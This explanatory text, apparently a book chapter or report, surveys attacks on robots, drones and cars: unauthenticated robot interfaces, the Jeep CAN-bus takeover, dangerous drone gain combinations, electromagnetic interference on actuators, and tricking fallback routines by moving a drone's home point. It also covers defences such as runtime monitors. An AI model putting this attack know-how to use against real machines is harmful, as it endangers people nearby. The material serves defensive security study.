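*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an intrusion into one robotic lawnmower could extend to others. The manufacturer had left a maintenance interface open, which gave anyone on the same network full access to the mower's computer. A file on that computer held the password for the server that relays messages between the mowers and the company, and all the mowers used the same password. The server also still had its default administrator login. The researchers found 267 mowers connected to the server and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

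An attacker needed only a Bluetooth connection to command a window-cleaning robot. The robot required no pairing or password and carried out commands to its motors, so somebody nearby might be able to switch off the suction that holds it to the glass. Each command carried a checksum, but anyone can calculate one, so it detects only accidental errors. The robot also obeyed repeated commands, so an attacker could record a genuine one and replay it.

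Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a military-style robot dog, had a similar security flaw. Anyone connected to its internal Wi-Fi could steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

Attackers can also get in through updates, because the machine trusts the new software it installs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, reports that the robot maker Unitree encrypted its updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material and alter them. When INCIBE published the record in February 2026, there was no publicly known way to get an altered update onto a robot. A digital signature would protect updates better than encryption, since only the manufacturer can produce it and the robot needs no secret key to check it.

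Maintenance staff can bring malware into a machine that has no internet connection. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a virus that reached the control systems of US Predator and Reaper drones in 2011 and recorded the pilots' keystrokes. It travelled on removable drives, which staff carried between networks that were supposed to be separate.

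### A bus that does not identify the sender

In a car, the control units for the brakes, steering, engine and doors exchange messages over shared wires called the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. Bosch developed it in the 1980s to replace bundles of separate cables. Cars then had no radio link through which an attacker could reach the bus.

A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, up to 8 bytes of data and a checksum. The identifier indicates what the data represent, such as a wheel speed, and how urgent they are, but the message has no field for its sender. Every unit receives every message and uses the ones whose identifiers it needs. This makes it easy to add a unit, because the others need not be changed. But if a steering command arrives with the right identifier and format, the steering unit cannot determine whether the driving computer or a compromised radio sent it.

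In 2015, Miller and Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee remotely. The car's entertainment system ran a service that accepted commands over the mobile network without a login. The entertainment computer could not send CAN messages itself, but it could replace the software on a neighbouring chip that could, and the chip did not check where the new software came from. Miller and Valasek could then use that chip to cut the drive on a motorway and disable the brakes at low speed.

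The researchers could turn the steering wheel only while the car was reversing slowly, because some control units checked the car's speed or detected conflicting messages. In 2016, using a cable connected to the car, they disabled a genuine control unit so that it no longer sent conflicting messages, and could then turn the wheel at higher speeds. The checks had limited the attack for a while, although they were probably designed to catch faults.

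Robots can have the same weakness without a CAN bus. Their programs exchange data through middleware, software that delivers messages to any program that requests them. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes taking full control of Unitree's Go2 robot dog by sending its middleware unauthenticated messages. On a later software version, altering a database in the owner's phone app also gave full control.

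### Authenticating messages

The message authentication codes that protect sensor data can also protect commands. The sender calculates the code from a secret key, the data and a counter, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. The counter increases with every message, so a replayed message fails the check.

One common arrangement, from the car industry's AUTOSAR standard, uses 24 of the 64 data bits in an ordinary CAN message for the code and 8 for the counter, leaving half for the content. A random guess at a 24-bit code succeeds once in about 16.8 million attempts, so an attacker who sent 1,000 guesses a second would need 4.7 hours on average. The receiver could raise an alarm long before that, but if it reacted by ignoring all messages with that identifier, the attacker could block genuine braking commands by sending bad codes.

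Newer versions of the bus carry longer messages, which solves the problem of space, but managing keys is still a burden. The manufacturer has to install keys in every unit and protect them there, and a garage that replaces a brake unit needs a secure way to give the new one its key. Authenticating only some messages can be enough for sensor data, but it is less useful for braking commands because a single forged command may cause an accident.

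Authentication also fails if the attacker controls a computer that holds the key. An attacker who compromises the van's driving computer can use it to sign a command to accelerate towards a crossing, and the command will pass the motor controller's authentication check.

### Isolating critical code

Isolation limits what a compromised program can reach. In the Jeep, a chip that rejected unsigned software would have prevented the entertainment system from reaching the brakes. Many vehicles now have a gateway between their networks that passes on only certain messages, so the entertainment system can receive the vehicle's speed but cannot send a steering command.

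Programs on the same computer can be kept apart too. The seL4 core in DARPA's quadcopter gives each program its own memory and permits only specified messages between programs, and its proof covers these boundaries. When DARPA's programme also tested seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter, attackers who started with full control of the part running the camera software could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls from it.

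The original proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code, whereas an autopilot has hundreds of thousands. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it does not cover mistakes in the programs that run on top. Isolation also takes computing time. Suppose a drone's rate controller runs every 2.5 milliseconds and has 1 millisecond reserved in each cycle. No other program can delay it, but the camera software cannot use that 40 per cent of the processor's time, even when the controller finishes early.

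An autonomous machine has to accept some messages from outside to work. A drone, for example, must let its ground station adjust its settings, so an attacker who takes over the ground station can adjust them too.

### Settings that the program accepts

*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) examines what such an attacker could change. ArduPilot accepts new values for many settings over MAVLink, the protocol that links drones with ground stations. Some settings limit how far the drone may tilt or how fast it may accelerate. Others determine when the position filter rejects a measurement as an outlier, so loosening them makes a later satellite spoofing attack easier.

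The gains of the flight controller are especially sensitive. A PID controller calculates its command from the error *e*, the difference between the desired and the actual state:

*u* = *k*ₚ·*e* + *k*ᵢ·(accumulated past error) + *k*_d·(rate of change of *e*)

The first term counters the present error. The second removes errors that persist, such as drift in a steady wind, and the third damps the movement. If the second term is too strong, the drone keeps correcting after it has reached the right position and overshoots, first in one direction and then in the other.

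Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, start from a textbook condition for stability. In a simplified model with two constants *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the drone's own dynamics, the errors die away if *k*ₚ + *a*₁, *k*_d + *a*₂ and *k*ᵢ are all positive and

(*k*ₚ + *a*₁)·(*k*_d + *a*₂) > *k*ᵢ

Take *a*₁ = 0, *a*₂ = 0.5 and *k*_d = 0.5, so that the left side simply equals *k*ₚ:

| *k*ₚ | *k*ᵢ | Condition | Result |
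|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 > 1 | Stable |
| 4 | 3 | 4 > 3 | Stable |
| 2 | 3 | 2 < 3 | Unstable |

A program that checks each setting separately has to allow 2 for *k*ₚ and 3 for *k*ᵢ, since each value occurs in some stable combination. Together they make the drone swing, with the swings doubling in size about every five seconds. A swing of 10 centimetres would grow to 1.6 metres in 20 seconds. The software does not crash or report an error, because it is calculating correctly with the settings it has.

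### Fuzzing a drone

A fuzzer is a program that tests software by feeding it many varied inputs. An ordinary fuzzer looks for software crashes, so it would miss the unstable drone. Fuzzers for autopilots therefore connect the software to a simulated aircraft and search for failures much as falsification does. They change an input, such as a gain, a pilot command or the wind strength, and check the flight against a rule, for example that the drone must stay within a certain distance of its route. If a change brings the drone closer to breaking the rule, the fuzzer changes the input further in the same direction.

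Two early tools showed that such flaws are common. RVFuzzer (2019) narrowed down the safe range of each setting by repeated halving and found 89 cases in which autopilots accepted dangerous values, 87 of them previously unknown. PGFuzz (2021) checked flights against rules its developers wrote from the autopilots' documentation and found 156 previously unknown bugs.

But settings that are each within their safe range can still be dangerous in combination. ArduPilot's documented ranges for one set of three gains allow about 6 million combinations. At 100 seconds per simulated flight, testing them all would take 19 years. RouthSearch, by Wang and colleagues, saves time by looking only for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. It fixes *k*ₚ, uses the stability condition as a guide to the boundary's shape, and follows the boundary in small steps. At each step it adjusts *k*ᵢ up or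 down until simulated flights change from safe to unsafe.

The real boundary is jagged, because wind, sensor noise and the flight mode all shift it. In tests with eight flight modes of PX4 and ArduPilot, RouthSearch identified unsafe combinations of settings with 92 per cent accuracy. It found 3,853 of them in 48 hours, compared with 449 for PGFuzz. Neighbouring combinations fail for the same reason, so the number of separate flaws is much smaller. The work led to the discovery of three bugs in the autopilots' code. The method could miss an isolated group of unsafe settings inside the safe region, although Wang and colleagues saw none.

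An autopilot could use the boundary to reject a dangerous combination before applying it. This would also protect against an operator's mistake. But the manufacturer would need a separate boundary for each flight mode, and probably for each type of drone and load.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) presents SaFUZZ, a fuzzer that tests how small drones change flight modes. It varies the delay before a mode change, the throttle position, the wind and the quality of satellite and compass data, then groups the failures by likely cause. Mode changes need testing because a setting that is harmless in one mode can be dangerous in the next. For instance, if a pilot takes over from the computer with the throttle stick low, the drone may suddenly lose height.

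*RisConFix* (2025) uses a language model to repair settings that made a simulated flight unstable. The model receives the type of instability, the current values and the permitted range of each setting, and proposes new values within those ranges. Since permitted values can be dangerous in combination, every proposal needs testing in another simulated flight before a real drone uses it.

### Taking over a humanoid robot

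In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Both work on firmware, the software built into the robot, up to version 1.5.2:

| | Over Bluetooth | Over the local network |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability record | CVE-2026-76640 | CVE-2026-76639 |
| Access needed | Being within Bluetooth range, without pairing | A network connection to the robot, without a login |
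| Control gained | Full control of the computer that runs its movement | The same |
| Severity out of 10 | 7.7 | 8.7 |

The scores come from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* explains the lower score. It rates the Bluetooth attack as complex, the damage to the robot's own data and software as high, and the effect on anything beyond the robot as none. The score therefore leaves out the danger to people near the robot, which weighs about 40 kilograms. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks.

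The Bluetooth route depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service. The robot gave its secret key to any device nearby, encrypted so that only Unitree could read it. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the cloud service decrypted the key for anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. An attacker could therefore get the key without breaking the encryption and use it to reach the robot's Wi-Fi setup, where a memory error allowed them to run their own program. Laflamme also used one G1 to attack another in the same room.

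Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Since then, an attacker has needed either an account linked to the robot or the robot's key, obtained in an earlier attack. The memory error was in the robot itself and took longer to fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked this. Installing it is the safer choice, but owners cannot yet rely on an independent test.

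Others had broken into the G1 before. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2025 in the Bluetooth Wi-Fi setup of four Unitree models, including the G1. At a conference of the German hacker association CCC, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Two of these three attacks exploited the cloud, so testing only the robot would not have been enough.

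### Counting robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, a public database of such flaws went online, covering published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software they depend on. The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, built it with VicOne. According to The Robot Report, VicOne helps manufacturers find and manage security risks.

Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of the group's first analysis, with data up to 16 November:

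| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws open to attack over a network, without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records describe an attack that requires touching the hardware. Robots may still be vulnerable to such attacks, since the database contains only what researchers have looked for and published, and many of them prefer to look for flaws they can exploit from a distance. A weakness in a gyroscope's response to sound, for example, may never be recorded.

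The share of fixed flaws is more worrying, though some manufacturers may have fixed a flaw without announcing it. For AI software, the group found evidence of a fix in 90 per cent of cases. The figure for physical safety is the group's judgement about possible effects and does not come from tests on moving robots.

### Faster discovery with AI

AI tools have made it much quicker to find flaws in software. Monthly disclosures across all kinds of software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google's researchers found that AI was changing both the pace of discovery and the kinds of flaws found. Half of the flaws discovered by AI let attackers run their own programs remotely, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

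For robots, the most direct evidence comes from the study of the lawnmower and the window cleaner. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent called CAI only the name of each product, while human operators guided the work and stepped in for safety. CAI found 38 flaws: 9 in the lawnmower, 17 in the window cleaner and 12 in a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. The researchers estimate that CAI was three to five times as fast as human experts.

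They also write that these discoveries would previously have taken months of specialised research. That is hard to reconcile with their own comparison, in which an independent human team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours with similar results. The times were approximate, the conditions were not controlled, and most of the authors work for the company that makes CAI. The 38 flaws are still good evidence that AI can find serious weaknesses in consumer robots, though many were simple, such as missing passwords. IOActive (2026), a security firm with a researcher among the authors, considers the lower demand for expertise more important than the speed. Testing that would require giving the tool to people without security training.

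None of the three products was a road vehicle or a drone, and their results do not show how AI would perform against a car with gateways and authenticated messages. VicOne has found more than 180 previously unknown flaws in cars and robots, but that total does not measure AI's contribution.

AI may soon be more useful for flaws specific to control software. In December 2026, Anthropic showed that its Claude models could find logic bugs, in which a program does the wrong thing without crashing. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Claude found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when given only the code. The unstable drone is a similar problem, but the mistake appears only when the code is combined with the physics of the aircraft, so an AI tool would probably also need a simulator.

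### Why machines in the field stay unpatched

Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws before anyone else does, but repairing a machine in the field takes longer than finding its flaws. Shark's robot vacuums could command one another until the company corrected the permissions on its cloud service, and owners did not have to install anything. But a flaw in the machine's own software requires an update on every unit, including those switched off or out of radio range. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler mailed USB sticks to Jeep owners so they could install the repair themselves.

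The manufacturer also has to test how the updated machine moves. A patch that adds a security check to a drone's control loop also adds delay, so it needs new flight tests. Some manufacturers may not respond at all. For the flaws in the Vision 60 robot dog, INCIBE's advisory listed no solution.

Publishing a patch can increase the danger for machines that have not received it. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the patch repaired, and attack machines that still lack it. If attackers need a day to do this and a fleet operator needs three weeks to update all its vans, the last vans updated are exposed to a known flaw for nearly three weeks.

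Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose defensive AI agents that write, test and install patches in real time. This seems reasonable for changing a shared password or closing a maintenance interface. It would be much riskier for control code, where a faulty patch could cause an accident.

An operator can often block an attacker's route while waiting for a patch. In 2015 the mobile network provider Sprint blocked the connection that Miller and Valasek had used to reach the Jeeps, which protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the patch. A van company could switch off Bluetooth outside the depot if its staff do not need it to open the parcel lockers.

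## Actuators and the safeguards in front of them

An actuator has no means of verifying the source of its command. The van's steering motor is largely coils and magnets, and turns according to the current it receives. Authentication and isolation protect the command as far as the last processor. After that, the command becomes a voltage, a current and a force, and an attacker can interfere with those steps too.

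### From a number to a force

To steer 2 degrees left, the driving computer sends the angle to the steering unit in a bus message, which an intruder on the bus could forge. A processor in the unit calculates how much torque the motor needs and sends out electrical pulses. Power transistors switch the battery current on and off in time with the pulses, so longer pulses produce more current and more torque, a method called pulse-width modulation. Electric brakes work similarly, using a motor to press the pads or build up fluid pressure.

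On many small drones and model aircraft, the length of each pulse sent to the motor controller sets the commanded speed. A 1-millisecond pulse means stop and a 2-millisecond pulse means full speed, so interference that stretches a pulse from 1.5 to 1.6 milliseconds raises the commanded speed by a tenth of the range.

An attacker can corrupt a command before it leaves the computer. *ASGARD* (2026) describes an attacker who overwrites a drone's commands in memory, after the controller has written them and before the actuator reads them. Every check on the controller's inputs still passes, and hardware cut-outs built for the total loss of a motor don't react to a small, gradual change. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues plant a flaw in the controller itself by manipulating operational data so that the vehicle responds far too strongly at one frequency. A certain driving manoeuvre,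 or patches on the road, can then trigger that response.

The wires leading to an actuator can act as antennas and pick up an attacker's signals. Zhang and Rasmussen (2022), in *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems*, distinguish the control wire, which carries a few volts from the processor to the drive electronics, from the drive wire, which carries the motor's power. Overriding the signal on the drive wire takes much more energy, and in a brushless motor the attacker also has to match the timing of several currents.

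### Interference in the laboratory and in flight

Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators*, tested electromagnetic interference on a model aircraft with a 2.1-metre wingspan. They used a 20-watt amplifier and a flat antenna 35 centimetres square. Indoors, they could freeze the ailerons, the flaps that make the aircraft roll, from up to 50 centimetres away. They could also move the ailerons to chosen positions, but only from 25 centimetres and only with certain makes of servo motor.

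For the flight tests, the researchers mounted the attack equipment on the aircraft, 15 centimetres from the fuselage. In one flight, the attack froze the ailerons for 2.4 seconds, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down and lost 10 metres of height. The autopilot regained control of the ailerons too late to prevent a crash. In another flight, the attack forced the ailerons to one side for 1.7 seconds. The aircraft completed a full roll, lost about 10 metres and recovered.

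The physical effect is therefore well established, but its range is short. The team's simulations suggest that freezing the ailerons from 2 metres would take more than 500 watts, even with an antenna twice as wide. Range matters less for an attacker who can hide a device on a parked van.

Few other researchers have tried this. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) review more than 80 papers in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*. For vehicles and drones, their main table lists nine papers on attacks against sensors or sensor data lines and two on servo motors. They give the maximum range of the servo attacks as 15 centimetres, which matches the flight tests but not the bench tests. Bulusu (2025), in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, sorts faults and attacks into six layers, from the physical process to the network.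 None of these layers is the actuator, so an analyst who used the classification as a checklist could easily overlook the wire between the controller and the actuator.

One reason for the imbalance is probably the power an attack needs. A few tenths of a volt can falsify an analogue sensor's reading, while a false pulse on a control wire usually takes several volts. But nothing after the control wire can stop that pulse from reaching the motor, whereas software can reject an implausible sensor reading.

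Zhang and Rasmussen propose sending the same signal down two wires that pick up interference differently, and raising an alarm when the two signals no longer match. Their detector caught all 210 attacks in a test with a motor. It only raises an alarm, so the machine still needs time to respond. An optical fibre would keep interference out until the light is converted back to a voltage.

### How much time is left

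A motor's force is limited and cannot change instantly, so a false command lasting a few milliseconds may have no noticeable effect. The same limits also slow the correction when a false command does take effect. Some effects cannot be corrected at all, such as the worn components and fire that *Attacking Electric Motors for Fun and Profit* lists among the possible results of attacks on motors.

Analysts can calculate the time available with a reachable set, which contains every state that a machine could reach within a given time from a given starting point. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) defines it through the machine's equation of motion. In general form:

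*R*(*t*) = { *x*(*t*) : *x*(0) = *x*₀, *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*), *u* ∈ *U* }

Here *x* is the state, such as height and speed, *f* describes how the state changes, and *U* contains every command the attacker could impose. If *R*(*t*) includes a state from which the system cannot recover, the defence has to act before *t*.

Take a drone hovering at height *h*, and suppose the worst the attacker can do is cut its thrust. After *t* seconds it has fallen ½*gt*² and is falling at *gt*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Full thrust then slows the fall at a rate *a*, and the drone stops in time only if

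½*gt*² + (*gt*)²/(2*a*) ≤ *h*

| Height | Maximum thrust | Recovery must begin within | Impact without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Twice the weight | 1.0 s | 1.4 s |
| 10 m | 1.5 times the weight | 0.8 s | 1.4 s |
| 40 m | Twice the weight | 2.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 40 m | 1.5 times the weight | 1.6 s | 2.9 s |

The crash becomes unavoidable well before the drone reaches the ground, and sooner still if it carries a heavy parcel. If detection takes 0.5 seconds and the motors need 0.1 seconds to speed up, the loaded drone at 10 metres has about 0.2 seconds left for everything else.

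*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can be harmless or fatal depending on a robot's state. Half a second without thrust makes the unloaded drone drop about 2.5 metres, including the recovery. That hardly matters at 40 metres, but at 2 metres the drone hits the ground.

Engineers can gain time by limiting what an actuator will do. If the motor electronics never let thrust fall below half the drone's weight in flight, the time in the first row of the table increases from 1.0 to 1.65 seconds. The limit must come after the point of attack, because a limit in the flight software can't block a false pulse on the wire.

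The calculation also assumes that the drone stays level. An attacker who can tip it over can point its thrust at the ground. The drone then falls faster and has to right itself before it can climb. Leaving out this movement makes the reachable set too small and the answer too optimistic.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance uses a simple, trusted monitor that overrides a complex controller when the system is about to cross a safety limit. The classic version, the Simplex architecture, combines the monitor and the complex controller with a simple safe controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

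Suppose a drone is flying towards a building at 8 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out the worst that could happen before its next check. If the drone accelerated towards the building, it would cover 0.82 metres and reach 8.4 metres per second.
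3. The monitor adds the 8.82 metres that the safe controller would then need to stop. The safety boundary is therefore 9.64 metres from the building.
4. If the drone is farther away than that, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor switches to the safe controller, which brakes.
5. The complex controller gets control back only when there is a comfortable margin again. Without this rule, the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

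This arrangement does not require anyone to explain or trust the complex controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as separating capability from authority, meaning that a learned controller may propose any action, but the machine carries it out only while the monitor allows it.

A safety filter intervenes more gently, by changing each command as little as necessary. If *h* now stands for the safety margin, a common rule is

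*h*(next step) ≥ (1 − γ)·*h*(now)

With γ = 0.2 and a margin of 5 metres, the next command must leave a margin of at least 4 metres. The drone can approach the limit, but only more and more slowly.

Both designs have drawbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that filters have to solve an optimisation problem during operation and can make commands jitter. Simplex depends on the size of the region engineers can certify for the safe controller, meaning the states from which it will bring the machine back. If that region is small, the monitor takes over unnecessarily. The paper proposes keeping several safe controllers and computing the region during operation. In path-following tests, first in simulation and then on a physical robot, this design maintained safety under injected faults and while a controller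 trained by imitation was driving. However, injected faults don't test the design against an adversary who studies the monitor.

The monitor itself has to be correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that NASA flew on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. A tool proved that the monitors' generated code was correct, and randomised tests gave evidence that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. Neither the proof nor the tests establish that the position data the monitors receive is accurate.

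### A monitor with the same false position

Suppose a spoofed satellite signal makes the building seem 5 metres farther away than it is. The monitor switches to the safe controller when it calculates a distance of 9.64 metres, but the real distance is 4.64 metres and the drone needs 8 metres to stop. It hits the building at about 5 metres per second, even though the monitor and the safe controller both worked as designed.

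*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle false sensor readings without relying on any single sensor. It assumes that at most *s* of the drone's *p* measurements are false, but that it is not known which. The filter leaves out each possible group of *s* measurements in turn and uses the rest to calculate where the drone could be. It then permits only commands that are safe for all the resulting positions. If up to two of eight measurements may be false, there are 28 groups to check.

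In simulation, two of four sensor attacks made a drone with an ordinary filter break its limits. The secure filter kept the drone safe both in simulation and in tests on a real drone. The guarantee depends on *s*, which must cover every measurement that a single attack could falsify, such as those from all the satellite receivers on board.

Sometimes no command is safe for every possible position. Tan and colleagues then order the drone to stop moving, which suited their test area.

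Other researchers look for independent evidence. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) monitors only the commands sent to the machine and compares them with a precomputed bound, which can expose an attack that keeps the residuals normal. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception, on the principle that different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely to share a failure.

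### When the fallback is the danger

A van that brakes as a fallback on a level crossing could keep its distance from every object its monitor tracks and still be hit by an oncoming train. A drone that lands at once may come down on a road. Whoever chooses the safe controller has to decide where it is safe to use, and for many machines the answer changes from minute to minute.

A series of fallbacks can also end badly even when each one is safe on its own. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. It adds checks on whether the vehicle can still complete its route, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. A drone that has dodged several obstacles, for example, may no longer have enough battery to reach a landing site.

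An adversary who knows the fallback may trigger it on purpose. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* lists the autopilot's exception handling as one of four attack routes, and notes that forged radio commands can change where a drone returns. A thief could combine the two by moving the "home" point and then jamming the link, and the drone would fly to the location the thief chose. The paper leaves testing these routes to future work, so how easily they succeed is still an open question.

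Attackers can exploit other safeguards in similar ways. In bench tests by Dayanıklı and colleagues, interference stopped all three motor controllers tested. None restarted when the interference ended, because each first required a special start-up signal. That requirement presumably protects people's fingers on the ground, but in the air it turns a brief disturbance into a permanent loss of power. An attacker who cannot crash a drone that uses the secure filter might still hold it in place by feeding it enough contradictory data.

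Removing the fallbacks would be worse than keeping them, but analysts can treat each one as a function with its own attack paths and ask who would benefit if the machine stops, lands or returns home. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) formalizes part of this by requiring that, from every state on the way to safety, events the controller cannot prevent never lead back to a vulnerable or unsafe state. A return flight that depends on satellite navigation does not meet this condition if the attacker is spoofing satellite signals.

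### Rebuilding the state after an attack

Recovery methods try to restore accurate information to the controller so that it can do more than stop the vehicle. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that descends because a false satellite signal makes its reported height too great. The detector identifies a mismatch between the reported height and the commands. A recovery controller then replaces the reading with a prediction from a physical model and steers the drone back to a safe height. If the drone can identify the false sensor, it keeps using the others, which slightly improved recovery in the paper's comparison.

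A prediction without measurements soon becomes inaccurate. If the model misjudges acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared, the predicted position is off by 1.25 metres after 5 seconds and by 5 metres after 10. Prediction alone may be accurate enough for a landing, but not for delivering a parcel across a city.

The prediction also has to start from a correct state estimate, but the latest estimates may already be wrong by the time a detector raises an alarm. DeLorean, the system in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), therefore stores earlier states and accounts for the detection delay when choosing which to use. It identifies the sensors under attack, reconstructs their values from the stored data and combines them with readings from the other sensors. It has to use older data for slower attacks.

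Uncompromised sensors can limit the error for much longer. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates a spoofer that shifts a whole swarm of drones together. The distances between the drones stay correct, so they can't detect the spoofing by comparing positions with each other. But if a few drones can fix their positions independently of the spoofed signals, the others can work out their own positions from those drones. In tests with eight simulated drones running real autopilot software, this kept the error to 0.39 metres while the satellite positions drifted by 10.1 metres.

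Runtime assurance responds to danger whatever the cause, so it can act without anyone detecting an attack, whereas recovery requires knowing that something is false, and preferably what. The machine also needs somewhere safe to go, and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues note that current methods rely on safe areas that planners load before the mission. They propose that a language model pick a landing place from the camera image, for example an empty roof instead of a crowded one. Since the model could choose an unsafe or unreachable spot, they want a separate program to verify its choice. They had not yet evaluated the idea, and a slow model would not answer in time for a drone with less than a second to spare.

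A compromised actuator is harder to recover from than a compromised sensor, because software can ignore a false reading but a hijacked motor keeps applying force. *Path Invariance of a Quadrotor System under Cyber Attacks with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) studies how a drone could use three of its rotors to stay on its path while an attacker controls the fourth. The theory assumes that the drone knows the hijacked rotor's thrust at every instant, but few real drones measure this.

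It is also difficult to know when the attack is over. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) instead keeps the recovery controller on for a fixed period after each alarm, which is cautious but may be longer than necessary. Because an attacker can come back, *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) derives how long the restored controller must run to rebuild the safety margin before the next attack. If a drone loses 3 metres of height in each attack and regains 1 metre per second afterwards, attacks with less than 3 seconds between them will eventually bring it down, even though it survives the early ones.

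## Tracing errors through the whole system: when a component attack causes harm

An attack that reliably deceives one component may have no effect on the vehicle. The other sensors, the tracking software or the planner may reject a false detection, and the controller may correct any error that remains. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that defeated a detector more than 70 per cent of the time could still leave the complete driving system unaffected. But a small error can also grow as it passes through the software, until the vehicle brakes when there is no risk of a collision.

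To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to follow the error from module to module. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) does this with a System Error Propagation Graph (SEPG), which adds the conditions that Mission Aware's impact traces leave out.

### Nodes, attributes and conditions

An SEPG has three kinds of node. An attack node is the point where the adversary interferes, such as laser pulses fired into a LiDAR. An error node is a wrong value inside the machine, such as a detected car that does not exist. An impact node is a physical result, such as hard braking or a collision. In symbols,

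*G* = (*V*, *T*), with *V* = *V*<sub>attack</sub> ∪ *V*<sub>error</sub> ∪ *V*<sub>impact</sub>

Each transition in *T* leads from one or more nodes to one or more others and has a condition. If the van fails to detect a pedestrian only when both the camera and the LiDAR do, a single transition starts from both errors, much like an AND branch in an attack tree. Unlike an attack tree, which works back from the adversary's goal, an SEPG traces the error forwards.

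The conditions refer to six attributes of the nodes:

| Attribute | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Precision | How exactly the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Whether the error lasts for one frame (a single image or laser scan), for several, or for all of them |
| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults |
| Dynamic target | Whether the attacked vehicle is moving |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the error itself changes over time |
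| Distance | How close to the vehicle the false or missing object is |

Each error has a precision, continuity and intensity, which can be low, medium or high. The next error has the same attributes unless a rule changes them. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90 per cent of frames has at most medium continuity, and one that depends on uncontrollable conditions such as the weather has at most medium precision. Hard braking and collisions require a moving vehicle and a close object.

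Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements. They added remarks in ordinary language, such as "camera dominates sensor fusion", where the attributes were too crude. Software cannot check these remarks, so the graph records expert judgement and is not proof by itself.

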